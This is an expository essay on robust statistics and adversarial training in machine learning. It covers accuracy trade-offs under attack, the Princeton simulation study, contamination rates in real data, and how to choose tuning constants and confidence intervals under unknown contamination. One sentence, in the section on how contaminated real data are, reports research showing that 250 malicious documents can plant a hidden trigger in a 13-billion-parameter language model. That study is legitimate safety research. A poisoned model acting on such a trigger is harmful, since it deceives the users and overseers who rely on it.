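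Suppose an attack can move an input by a distance of at most r. If every two classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because an attacked input is still at most r from its own class and more than r from every other.

This proof depends on how far apart the classes are across all possible images, and distances within a sample are weak evidence of that. If we drew 50,000 observations from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features, the closest two with different labels would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the attack size of 0.06. The data would easily pass the test, although no classifier for that problem is both accurate and robust. With so many features, individual points are far apart by chance even when the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do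 not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images.

Their comparison of training and test accuracy is more persuasive. An adversarially trained network classified 93% of attacked CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 99.8% in training and 83.5% in testing. The network could therefore classify both attacked and unaltered training images accurately, but it generalised poorly. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved both kinds of accuracy. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it raised the standard accuracy of TRADES with weight 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

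### Limited data and unlabelled images

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how limited data can cause a loss of accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and robust model exists. The argument can be illustrated with two predictors whose true coefficients are 1 and 0. Suppose the training data carry no information about either coefficient, and the method picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data, which are (0, 0). Adding a correctly labelled altered example, x = (1, 1) with response 1, changes the estimate to (0.5, 0.5), which is better for the first coefficient and worse for the second. If the predictors have variances 1 and 4, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 1.25. Enough further data would determine both coefficients and remove the harm.

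In their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as the number of labelled images grew. They then added 500,000 unlabelled images through robust self-training, in which an ordinary model labels the extra images and a second model trains adversarially on all the images. They prove that, for linear regression without noise, this procedure never increases the standard error. The table gives their results for attacks of size 8/255.

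| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding unlabelled images to adversarial training reduces the accuracy lost relative to ordinary training from 7.9 points to 3.4. Ordinary training also improves with these images, reaching 96.4%, so the loss is 4.6 points when both methods use them. Limited data therefore explain a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10, but these experiments do not show that more data would remove the rest.

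Another possible cause is a model too simple to be both accurate and robust. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) study two-class problems with no restriction on the classifier. They prove that the best decision boundary under attack lies within a distance of order √r of the most accurate boundary, or of order r if that boundary is smooth.

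A small distance can still matter because, in the example with 10,000 weak features, the two class means are only 0.03 from the midpoint in each of those features. The finite-sample guarantee also requires at least about r^(−1.5d) observations for d features. With r = 0.1 and ten features, that is 10¹⁵ observations, ignoring constants. A CIFAR-10 image has far more than ten features, with 3,072 colour values.

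### The gap on current benchmarks

Papers on robust models often omit the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The last column of the table gives the average loss of accuracy for robust models where an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture has a published result.

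| Data set and attack size | Best ordinary model, standard accuracy | Most robust model, standard accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Average loss, same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
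| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also use stronger architectures and sometimes more data. The last column removes the difference in architecture, but its ImageNet baselines come from older training recipes, so it may understate the loss. The average standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, the year of the newest models on the leaderboard.

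Larger models and more data may not close the rest of the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models on up to 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% robust accuracy. They predict from the trend across model and data sizes that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors available at the time.

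In a small test, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that an altered input keeps its true label. This assumption seems to fail for some images at a perturbation size of 8/255, and we should not expect any training method to recover the original labels of those images.

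Studies of how model size affects robustness appear to disagree because they alter inputs in different ways. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. That average covers random changes, masks and image corruptions, most of which were not designed to fool the particular model being tested. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested deliberate attacks on three undefended image-search models with 21 to 300 million parameters. All three failed almost completely, with an average precision below 1.6%.

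### Optimistic and pessimistic estimation

Adversarial training is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, which chooses the parameters θ that do best under the worst distribution Q in some set around the data:

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[loss(θ)].

For adversarial training, the set contains every distribution that an opponent can produce by moving each input by at most r. Blanchet and colleagues contrast this with classical robust statistics, where the damage has already happened and the statistician looks for a clean distribution that could lie behind the data. The corresponding problem is

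min over θ of min over Q of E_Q[loss(θ)].

Least trimmed squares has this form, since it chooses both the estimate and the observations to keep.

The ten sleep differences show how much the two approaches differ. Let the loss be the squared distance from the estimate, and let Q be any five of the ten values. The optimistic method minimizes the loss on the five values that fit best, while the pessimistic method minimizes it on the five that fit worst.

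| Estimate | As published | 4.6 entered as 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 5.72 |
| Optimistic (best five values) | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Pessimistic (worst five values) | 1.76 | 9.80 |

The clerk's error distorts the pessimistic estimate more than it distorts the mean, because the pessimistic estimate gives the bad value more weight. Adversarial training likewise raises the loss on every training example and does not reduce the weight of any, so it does not protect against label noise.

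Both kinds of robustness give up information that is useful but easy to corrupt. The Huber estimator limits the influence of extreme values even when they are genuine, and a robust classifier discounts thousands of weak but informative features. But on clean symmetric data the Huber estimator and the mean converge to the same centre, so about 5% more observations make up for a 5% loss of efficiency. In the regression example, the coefficients with the lowest error under attack converge to about half the true ones, so more data cannot remove the difference.

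A remedy like Gervini and Yohai's data-dependent cut-off is also unavailable here, because training data contain no evidence about future attacks. A model with fixed protection therefore gives up some accuracy on ordinary inputs even if nobody ever attacks it.

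## What simulations and real data show about the cost

A robust method is worth using if bad data are common and harmful enough to justify losing some accuracy on clean data. Statisticians have studied this trade-off by simulating samples from known distributions and by applying estimators to old measurements of quantities whose true values are now known.

### The Princeton study

Just before Christmas 1970, David Andrews proposed a joint simulation study to the other robustness researchers then at Princeton. He, Peter Bickel, Hampel, Huber, William Rogers and Tukey published it in 1972 as *Robust Estimates of Location*. According to Huber, most of them were more interested in regression, but they could finish only a narrow problem by June. They therefore studied estimates of the centre of a symmetric distribution, comparing about 68 estimators in about 40 combinations of error distribution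 and sample size.

Random variation in such simulations is easily larger than the differences between good estimators. Tukey avoided this problem with a method he called a Monte Carlo swindle. It works for observations of the form X = N/I, where N is standard normal and I is an independent positive variable. If I is constant, X is normal. If I is uniform between 0 and 1, X follows the slash distribution, whose tails are so long that it has no mean.

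The estimator uses only the values of X, but the person running the simulation also knows every I. Given these, the observations are normal with known variances 1/I², and the best estimate of the centre is their weighted mean W, with weights I². For any estimator T that shifts along with the data, the difference T − W is independent of W. If T is also unbiased, then

Var(T) = E[1/ΣIᵢ²] + E[(T − W)²].

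Only the second term depends on T. For normal data, the first term is 1/n, the variance of the mean, and the second is the extra variance that Anscombe called the premium. With 1,000 simulated samples, a direct estimate of the 10% trimmed mean's variance has a standard error of about 4.5%, almost as large as the 6% premium. The swindle reduces the standard error to about 0.3 percentage points. A direct simulation would need about 300 times as many samples to be as precise.

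The study considered only long-tailed departures from the normal distribution. Kafadar describes how it led to the idea of three "corners", extreme cases meant to surround the situations that arise in practice:

- All the observations are normal.
- All but one are standard normal, and the last comes from a normal distribution with ten times the standard deviation.
- All the observations follow the slash distribution, which Tukey called as unrealistic as the normal "but in the opposite direction".

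In a sample of 20, the single wild observation raises the variance of the mean from 1/n to 5.95/n. If we knew which observation was wild and discarded it, the variance would be 1.05/n.

One can then judge an estimator by its lowest efficiency over the corners, hoping it does at least as well between them. The next table applies this criterion to large samples, where exact formulas exist. It replaces the single wild observation, which has no large-sample counterpart, with a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The Huber estimator and the three-part Hampel estimator described earlier both use the median absolute deviation to measure spread. Variances are multiplied by n.

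| Estimator | Normal | t, 3 degrees of freedom | Slash | Lowest efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.00 | 1.50 | 4.85 | |
| Mean | 1.00 | 3.00 | ∞ | 0% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.06 | 1.61 | 8.38 | 58% |
| 25% trimmed mean | 1.20 | 1.52 | 5.58 | 84% |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.85 | 6.28 | 64% |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1.05 | 1.59 | 6.94 | 70% |
| Hampel | 1.03 | 1.63 | 6.44 | 75% |

The 25% trimmed mean does best by this criterion, although its premium on normal data is 20%. The ranking depends on how extreme the corners are. Without the slash distribution, the lowest efficiency of the 25% trimmed mean is still 84%, but those of the 10% trimmed mean, the Huber estimator and the Hampel estimator rise to between 92% and 95%.

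The Princeton group disagreed about which distributions to include. Huber had to persuade Tukey to include the t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which Tukey thought was too close to the normal. A few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too long-tailed to be of practical interest. Huber believes the truth is somewhere in between.

The mean is only 50% efficient for that distribution. By comparison, the 10% trimmed mean and the Huber and Hampel estimators lose little efficiency on normal data. Tukey advised that users can treat efficiencies between 90% and 100% as nearly the same, which would make all three nearly equivalent to the mean on normal data. He had written in 1960 that it is not worth reading an efficiency more precisely than to within a tenth of its value.

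### Measurements of known constants

The Princeton group chose its distributions because it expected long tails, so its results could not show whether real data have them. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, tried eleven estimators on real measurements. Such a test requires known true values, and *Historical Data Sets* explains that Stigler therefore used old experiments on physical constants that scientists have since measured very accurately. His twenty data sets were measurements of the sun's parallax from 1761, of the earth's mean density from 1798, and of the speed of light from around 1880.

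Light trimming improved somewhat on the mean, but the mean compared favourably with many of the newer estimators. This was a disappointing result after a decade of work on designing alternatives to the mean.

R Documentation's *Cavendish's Determinations of the Density of the Earth* notes that trimmed means did as well as or better than more elaborate estimators on historical data sets that include Henry Cavendish's 29 measurements of the earth's density, in units of the density of water. Some copies of his list give 5.07 and 5.68 where others give 4.07 and 5.86, presumably because someone miscopied a digit in the first reading and swapped two digits in the second.

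| Estimate | List with 5.07 and 5.68 | List with 4.07 and 5.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.45 | 5.42 |
| Trimmed mean, three dropped at each end | 5.46 | 5.46 |
| Median | 5.46 | 5.46 |

The modern value is 5.51. The copying errors move the mean by 0.03 and leave the other two estimates unchanged to two decimal places. The robust estimates are still too low by about 0.05, slightly more than the mean's standard error of 0.04. Some of this gap may come from a systematic error in the experiment, which no way of averaging the readings can remove.

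Systematic error can hide both the efficiency a robust estimator loses on clean data and the accuracy it gains on contaminated data, because it adds the same squared bias to every estimator's mean squared error. Albert Michelson's 100 measurements of the speed of light from 1879 average 299,852 km/s, about 60 km/s above the modern value. Their standard deviation is 79 km/s, so the mean of 20 readings has a standard error of about 18 km/s, less than a third of the error in the average. An estimator with a variance 57% higher than the mean's, as the median has on normal data, would therefore have a mean squared error less than 5% higher. Halving the variance would lower the mean squared error by only about 4%.

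Twenty data sets are also too few to measure a small loss of efficiency, even without systematic error. On normal data, the squared error of the 10% trimmed mean is larger than that of the mean by an average of 6% of the mean's variance. This difference has a standard deviation of about 50% between data sets, so its average over twenty data sets has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to 3 points, half the average difference, would take about 275 data sets.

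The twenty data sets were not independent tests either. According to *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data*, Stigler divided Michelson's 1879 measurements into five sets of 20 for convenience, and several later researchers wrongly assumed that Michelson had taken them in those sets. Michelson made as many as ten measurements on some days and none on others, and changed several conditions between experiments. Treating the measurements as independent draws from one distribution is only a first approximation.

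In 1982, David Rocke and two colleagues re-examined whether robust estimators are really necessary and judged them more favourably than Stigler had. Stigler's result is still good evidence that heavy protection brings little benefit when careful scientists measure a constant and systematic error dominates. It is much weaker evidence about routine data, where gross errors are more common.

### How contaminated real data are

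Hampel collected error rates from several fields besides the medical and seismological data described earlier. Paul Olmstead put the share of "wild shots" in engineering data at about 10%. Cuthbert Daniel considered anything from less than 1% to 20% usual for industrial data. He could find nothing wrong in one set of about 3,000 values, but cited it as a rather exceptional case. Huber's range of 1–10% for gross errors covers most of these figures.

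At the contamination rates Hampel considered usual, the efficiency that trimming loses on clean data is small compared with the protection it gives. Suppose the good values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the bad values from one with the same centre and standard deviation 5. The 10% trimmed mean is then more accurate than the mean once the bad values exceed about 0.3% of the data. At 5%, the low end of Hampel's range, the trimmed mean has variance 1.20/n, compared with 2.20/n for the mean.

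Data without gross errors can still have long tails. Jeffreys found them even in careful measurements made under uniform conditions, and combining the work of different observers gave still longer tails. Some series were closer to normal, but their errors were often markedly correlated, which violates the standard assumption of independence.

Machine-learning data sets have comparable error rates. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The rate was at least 6% for the ImageNet validation set and about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, but only 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST. The efficiency given up by using a robust loss function is therefore harder to justify for MNIST than for QuickDraw.

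These percentages describe accidental errors. A few examples chosen by an attacker can have a far larger effect than their share of the data suggests. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that 250 malicious documents, 0.00016% of the training text, could plant a hidden trigger in a language model with 13 billion parameters.

### The premium of a neural Bayesian estimator

A more recent experiment measured how much efficiency is lost in exchange for robustness when a neural network learns estimators from simulated data. In Bayesian statistics, the posterior distribution describes how plausible each parameter value is given the data. Calculating it for each data set can be slow. Amortised Bayesian inference instead trains a network on many simulated data sets with known parameters. The network can then produce a posterior for any new data set almost instantly.

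Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, first trained a network to estimate the mean of normal data with standard deviation 1, drawing the true means from a standard normal distribution. The exact posterior mean is then the sum of the n observations divided by n + 1. Adding an observation at a distant value x moves this estimate by about x/(n + 2), a shift that grows without limit as x grows. The network's estimates behaved in the same way.

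They then trained three more networks on contaminated simulations. Each observation had a 10% chance of coming from a t-distribution with the same centre, with 1, 3 or 5 degrees of freedom depending on the network. The training target was still the true mean, so the networks learned to discount outliers without any change to the loss function. For the network trained with 1 degree of freedom (the very long-tailed Cauchy distribution), an observation's influence closely followed Tukey's biweight with a cut-off of 6. Very distant values distorted the other two networks' estimates more, probably because their training data contained almost none.

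To measure how much efficiency the robust networks lose on clean data, Wu and colleagues applied all four networks to 20,000 clean samples of 20 observations each. A ratio below 1 in the table means the robust network has the larger error or posterior variance.

| Contamination used in training | Absolute error, standard / robust | Posterior variance, standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| t, 1 degree of freedom | 0.999 | 0.909 |
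| t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.999 | 0.968 |

They describe the lower posterior variance ratio as an efficiency loss, about 9% for the first network, and compare it with losses of 5% to 17% for three classical M-estimators in samples of 20. But the M-estimators' losses measure how much the estimates scatter around the truth, whereas a posterior variance is the uncertainty that the network reports. The first column shows that the robust networks' estimates were almost as accurate as the standard network's.

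The true loss of efficiency on clean data is probably a little higher than that column shows, because the published formula averages the ratios of individual errors, which is an unreliable way to compare estimators. For maximum likelihood under the same 10% Cauchy mixture, a large-sample calculation gives a variance 1.3% higher on clean data. The reported variance would be about 6% higher, because the method allows for the chance that some observations are bad. A user with clean data therefore loses little accuracy but gets wider intervals than necessary.

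The loss of efficiency was much larger for the drift diffusion model, which psychologists use to analyse quick choices between two answers. In this model, evidence accumulates at an average rate, the drift, until it reaches one of two boundaries. The distance between the boundaries represents caution. Another parameter, the non-decision time, is the time taken to see the stimulus and move the hand.

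On 10,000 clean data sets of 100 trials, the absolute error ratios of the network trained with Cauchy-type contamination ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across the five parameters. Its posterior variance ratio for the non-decision time was 0.57. The non-decision time must be shorter than the fastest response, so the fastest responses carry much of the information about it. But those responses may also be accidental key presses, so they are the ones whose influence a robust method most needs to limit. Training with contamination spread evenly between 0 and 20 seconds reduced accuracy less, with error ratios of 0.85 to 0.94, but gave weaker protection against very fast responses.

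A single bad response could distort the standard network's estimates, but the network trained with Cauchy-type contamination tolerated bad values in about 25% of the trials in one of the two experimental conditions. Wu and colleagues then reanalysed an experiment in which three people judged whether patterns were bright or dark. Each person completed about 4,000 trials under instructions to be fast and about 4,000 under instructions to be accurate. People told to hurry should be less cautious, and only the robust network's estimates showed this. For two participants, a few responses faster than 0.2 seconds made the standard network greatly underestimate the non-decision time and overestimate caution.

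Training with less than 10% contamination reduced the loss on clean data but also lowered the breakdown point. The researcher must choose this percentage before training, usually without knowing how many of the real observations are bad.

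## When the amount of contamination is unknown

The best tuning constant, k, depends on how much of the data is bad. In Huber's game, k should be 1.945 for 1% contamination and 1.140 for 10%, but analysts rarely know the percentage. They cannot in general determine it from the data, because some bad values may look exactly like good ones.

### Testing for outliers first

An obvious remedy is to test for contamination and use a robust method if the test finds any, and the efficient method otherwise. Suppose we have 100 normal readings with known σ, and a few of them contain an error of +4σ. We compute the mean and the Huber estimator with k = 1.345. On clean data, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.023σ, so we use the mean if they differ by less than 1.96 times this, and the Huber estimator otherwise. The table gives approximate mean squared errors in units of σ²/n.

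| Bad readings among 100 | Mean | Huber estimator | Test, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 1.34 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.85 | 1.87 |

On clean data, testing for contamination first lowers the excess error from 5% to about 1.5%. With two bad readings, the test misses the contamination in nearly half of all samples, and the error is 12% higher than if we always used the Huber estimator. With five bad readings, it rarely misses the contamination. Testing first therefore reduces the average error only if clean samples are at least about four times as common as samples with two bad readings.

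The test can also make the confidence interval seem more reliable than it is. On normal data the mean is independent of the difference between the two estimates, so passing the test gives no information about the error of the mean. With two bad readings, the usual 95% interval around the mean contains the true value only 87% of the time, even in samples that pass.

Discarding outliers distorts standard errors even when the data are clean. The older rule drops every value more than 2.5 robust standard deviations from the median. On clean normal data, this makes the standard deviation of the remaining values 4.5% too small. It also raises the variance of the estimate by 11%, because which values stay depends on the median, a noisy estimate. An analyst who treats the remaining values as an ordinary sample gets a standard error 9% too small and a nominal 95% interval with about 93% coverage.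 Gervini and Yohai's data-dependent cut-off removes this problem in very large samples, but not in samples of 100.

### Choosing the tuning constant from the data

One can also use a single method and choose its tuning constant from the data. In 2005 Jane Warwick and Chris Jones proposed choosing the constant that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error. They worked with the density power divergence, whose constant α sets how strongly the method discounts improbable observations. For each α, their criterion adds the estimated variance to the squared distance between the estimate and a robust pilot estimate, which stands in for the unknown true value.

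For the ten sleep differences, suppose σ is 0.593 hours, as before, and the pilot is the estimate at α = 1, which is 1.26 hours. For simplicity, the variance comes from the formula for clean normal data. The mean (α = 0) has a variance of 0.035 and a squared distance from the pilot of 0.105, for a total of 0.140. The total falls to 0.037 at α = 0.2 and rises to 0.054 at α = 1, so minimizing it gives a value near 0.2. But if the pilot is the mean, minimizing the total gives α = 0, which is the mean again.

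In 2021 Basak, Basu and Jones reduced this dependence on the pilot by using each chosen estimate as the next pilot until the choice stops changing. The final estimate then equals its pilot, so the squared distance between them is zero and the choice depends only on the estimated variance. This criterion can therefore miss one-sided errors close to the good data, which cause bias but add little variance.

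Another approach is to choose the α whose fitted distribution is closest to the sample. *Minimum Density Power Divergence Estimation for the Gamma Distribution* (Hazra, 2026) does this for monsoon rainfall in 36 regions of India, measuring closeness by the Cramér–von Mises distance, which is based on squared differences between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. In a sample of n values, a single wild value can change the observed cumulative distribution by at most 1/n at any point, so it has little effect on the choice. But the sample includes the bad values, and a large group of them on one side pulls the best-fitting distribution towards it.

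Cross-validation, which fits the model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest, has a similar difficulty because the held-out part is contaminated too. If we score predictions by squared error, the mean of the contaminated distribution scores best in a large sample, and that is the estimate we wanted to avoid. A robust score avoids this but needs its own tuning constant.

The density power estimate depends on the scale of the data as well as on α. *The response scale as a tuning parameter in robust Rayleigh regression* (Martín, 2026) shows that the same exponential data give different estimates when one analyses the values, their square roots or their logarithms. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer on all three scales. For data with a common mean, the paper's formulas give an efficiency at α = 1 of 51% on the original scale, 61% for square roots and 63% for logarithms.

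### Limiting the regret

An analyst can also look for one tuning constant that is never far from the best, whatever the contamination. Rieder, Kohl and Ruckdeschel (2001), in *The costs of not knowing the radius*, compared each estimator's worst-case error with that of the best estimator for the true amount of contamination, and minimised the largest ratio. They let the contamination proportion be r/√n, where r is the "radius" of the title, so that bias and random error stay comparable as the sample grows. The worst-case mean squared error, in units of σ²/n, is then

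V + r²γ²,

where V is the variance on clean data and γ is the gross-error sensitivity.

For the centre of normal data, the solution is a Huber estimator with k of about 0.72. The table shows how far three estimators exceed the lowest possible worst-case error for 100 observations. (For 10,000 observations, the same figures apply at a tenth of the contamination.)

| Contamination, n = 100 | Median | Huber, k = 0.72 | Huber, k = 1.345 |
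|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 18% | 5% |
| 2% | 41% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 6% | 2% | 26% |
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 51% |

With k = 0.72, the excess is at most 18.1% at any level of contamination, but with k = 1.345 it approaches 71% as contamination grows. Scale is harder to estimate, and the smallest achievable limit on the excess is 50.5%, compared with 172.1% for the most robust estimator, the median absolute deviation.

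Knowing the radius even roughly reduces the excess. Rieder (2013) reports in *Connections between Semiparametrics and Robustness* that the excess is at most 12.5% in all the models studied if the analyst can place the radius between a third and three times some value. He concludes that estimating the radius "hardly pays". That conclusion is fair if one takes every level of contamination equally seriously. But 18% is more than three times the usual 5% premium, and someone with 100 observations who is confident that at most 2% are bad does better with k = 1.345.

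### Adapting to an unknown symmetric shape

All the estimators above start from a normal model. If the errors are symmetric about the centre, one can do without a model and still match the best estimator for the true distribution in large samples. Charles Stein gave the condition that makes this possible in 1956, and Rudolf Beran and Charles Stone constructed such estimators in the mid-1970s. A typical version works as follows:

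1. Compute a rough estimate of the centre, such as the median.
2. Estimate the density of the residuals, and average it with its mirror image to make it symmetric.
3. Calculate the score and the Fisher information from this density.
4. Move the rough estimate by the average score of the residuals divided by the Fisher information.

Stein's condition explains why not knowing the shape of the density does not reduce efficiency in the limit. For a symmetric density, the score for the centre is an odd function, meaning it changes sign when reflected about the centre. A change of shape that preserves symmetry is an even function. The two are therefore uncorrelated, so a small error in the estimated shape does not shift the estimated centre.

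The gain over a good fixed estimator can be small. Under Tukey's 10% contamination, the best possible variance is about 1.26/n, compared with 1.30/n for the Huber estimator with k = 1.345.

Chris Klaassen proved in 1980 that, at every sample size, the promise of full efficiency also fails for some distributions. One example is a normal distribution with σ = 1 and two very narrow spikes added at equal distances on either side of the centre. Each spike has a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, and their combined probability is 10⁻⁵. An observation from a spike would locate the centre almost exactly, so the Fisher information rises from 1 to about ten million. With 1,000 observations, the large-sample formula gives a standard error of 0.00001. But 99% of such samples contain no observation from a spike, and their error is about 0.03. Rieder presents versions of this result for regression and time series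 and questions whether adaptive estimators are useful in practice.

In 2023 Shivam Gupta, Jasper Lee and Eric Price gave guarantees for finite samples by replacing the Fisher information with a smoothed version, calculated after adding a little normal noise to the distribution. With noise of standard deviation 0.01, the spikes add at most 0.1 to the information. The noise shrinks as the sample grows, so the guarantee approaches Stone's result without exceeding the accuracy possible at each sample size.

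Symmetry is a strong assumption when some of the data are wrong. If errors fall mainly on one side, the contaminated distribution has no centre of symmetry, and the estimate converges to a value that depends on the errors. Adapting the estimator to the shape of the distribution cannot bring its maximum bias below that of the median.

### Lepski's method

Some estimators need the contamination proportion as an input, such as the trimmed mean of Oliveira and colleagues. A general method that Oleg Lepski developed around 1990 removes this need at the price of a constant factor. It requires an error bound r(ε) for each contamination proportion ε, which holds with high probability whenever the true proportion is at most ε. The steps are:

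1. Choose a series of proportions, such as 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, the last of which is a safe upper limit.
2. Compute the estimate designed for each proportion, and draw an interval of r(ε) on either side of it.
3. Start from the largest proportion and move down as long as the new interval overlaps all the earlier ones.
4. Report the last estimate that passes.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Assumed contamination | Estimate | Error bound | Interval |
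|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 4% | 1.02 | 0.14 | 0.88 to 1.16 |
| 2% | 1.12 | 0.10 | 1.02 to 1.22 |
| 1% | 1.40 | 0.08 | 1.32 to 1.48 |

The first three intervals overlap, but the interval for 1% lies above the others, so the method reports 1.12.

To see why this works, suppose the true proportion is 3%. The bounds for 4% and 8% are valid, so both intervals contain the true value and must overlap. The method therefore never stops before reaching the estimate for 4%. If it goes further, the interval around the reported estimate overlaps the one for 4% and is no wider. The two estimates therefore differ by at most twice r(4%), and the reported one is within three times r(4%) of the true value. Someone who knew that the proportion was below 4% could guarantee an error of at most r(4%), so the method's guarantee is weaker by at most a factor of three, plus a little because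 the series has gaps.

This loss does not appear in results that ignore constants, but reducing an error by a factor of three usually takes nine times as many observations. The factor of three is a worst case, however, and estimating the centre of normal data does not require such a method, because the median attains the best rate without using ε.

Lepski's method gives a good estimate but does not show how accurate it is. In the example, the error is at most 0.30 if the contaminated proportion of the data is 2% or less, but the bound rises to 0.66 if the proportion is 8%. The overlapping intervals do not show which bound applies.

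### Why confidence intervals cannot adapt

A confidence interval has to state its own accuracy, and here an unknown ε does real damage. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, study normal data under Huber contamination. If ε is known, a valid 95% interval is

median ± 2.57σ(1.36/√n + ε),

whose length is of order σ(1/√n + ε), the best possible. If we know only that ε is at most 5%, the shortest interval that is always valid has a length of order

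σ(1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε)).

The second term vanishes when the data are clean, but the first remains. Halving 1/√log n requires raising the sample size to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

The reason is that clean data with one centre can look like contaminated data with another. Suppose the data are clean with centre 0 and σ = 1. They could equally have come from a population with centre r and 5% contamination if the bad values had the density

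20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r),

because 95% of φ(x − r) plus 5% of this density is exactly φ(x). The formula gives a valid density only where it is not negative, which is for x up to r/2 + log(20/19)/r. For r = 0.01, this limit is 5.13, and clean observations almost never exceed it. If we set the density to zero beyond the limit, the two populations become so similar that even 100 million observations could hardly distinguish them. A valid interval must therefore usually contain 0, 0.01 and, by symmetry, −0.01, which makes it at least 0.02σ long. The ordinary interval around the mean of 100 million clean observations is 0.0004σ long.

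Luo and Gao's adaptive interval uses extreme quantiles because the two explanations eventually differ in the tails. For each value t, it finds the point with a share 2(1 − Φ(t)) of the data above it, then subtracts t to estimate the centre. Under up to 5% contamination, this estimate is too low by at most 2/t, so adding 2/t gives an upper limit for the centre. The other tail gives a lower limit in the same way. The interval keeps the tightest upper and lower limits over a range of t that widens as the sample grows.

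The next table compares approximate lengths for clean data, in units of σ, using the published constants.

| Observations | Median interval, data known to be clean | Median interval, 5% contamination assumed | Adaptive interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Of the last two intervals, only the adaptive one keeps shrinking as the sample grows, so it is optimal by the theorem. But at any realistic sample size it is much longer than the simple interval, which always assumes 5% contamination. With 100 million observations, the shortest possible length is between 0.02σ and 0.26σ. In practice, an analyst who can't rule out 5% contamination should state that limit and use the simple interval.

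Lowering the upper bound on the contamination fraction ε helps much more than designing a better interval. Luo and Gao show that if the analyst can be sure ε is at most of order 1/√n, which is about 1% for 10,000 observations, not knowing its exact value lengthens the interval by at most a constant factor.

The extra length needed when the amount of contamination is unknown also depends on the shape of the clean distribution. For Laplace data with scale 1, the corresponding density of bad values is valid everywhere if r is at most log(20/19), or 0.051. No sample, however large, can then distinguish the two explanations, so the interval is always at least 0.10 long. The same kind of limit holds for t-distributions. But for uniform data, the length can shrink in proportion to 1/n + ε, because a shift in the centre moves the sharp edges of the distribution.

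An interval for a normal mean cannot shrink either if an opponent can remove good observations as well as add bad ones. An opponent who replaces 5% of the data can make a sample with a true mean of 0.125σ indistinguishable from clean data with a mean of 0.

### Counts, mixed groups and regression

With yes-or-no data, the ambiguity is easy to see. If 10% of the answers are "yes", the true rate may be 10% with clean data, or zero with 10% of the answers wrong. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, point out that an interval must cover both rates, whatever the sample size. The problem fades near the extremes. If all of 1,000 answers are "no", an interval from 0 to 0.015 is valid at the 95% level for any contamination below one half. When each observation is a count of successes in m trials, the length for a moderate success rate is of order

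(1/√m)·(1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε)) + 1/m,

which approaches the normal result as m grows. For random networks in which a fraction ε of the nodes have arbitrary links, Cho and colleagues prove that the interval cannot get shorter as ε falls, although the best point estimate has the same kind of error rate as with binomial data.

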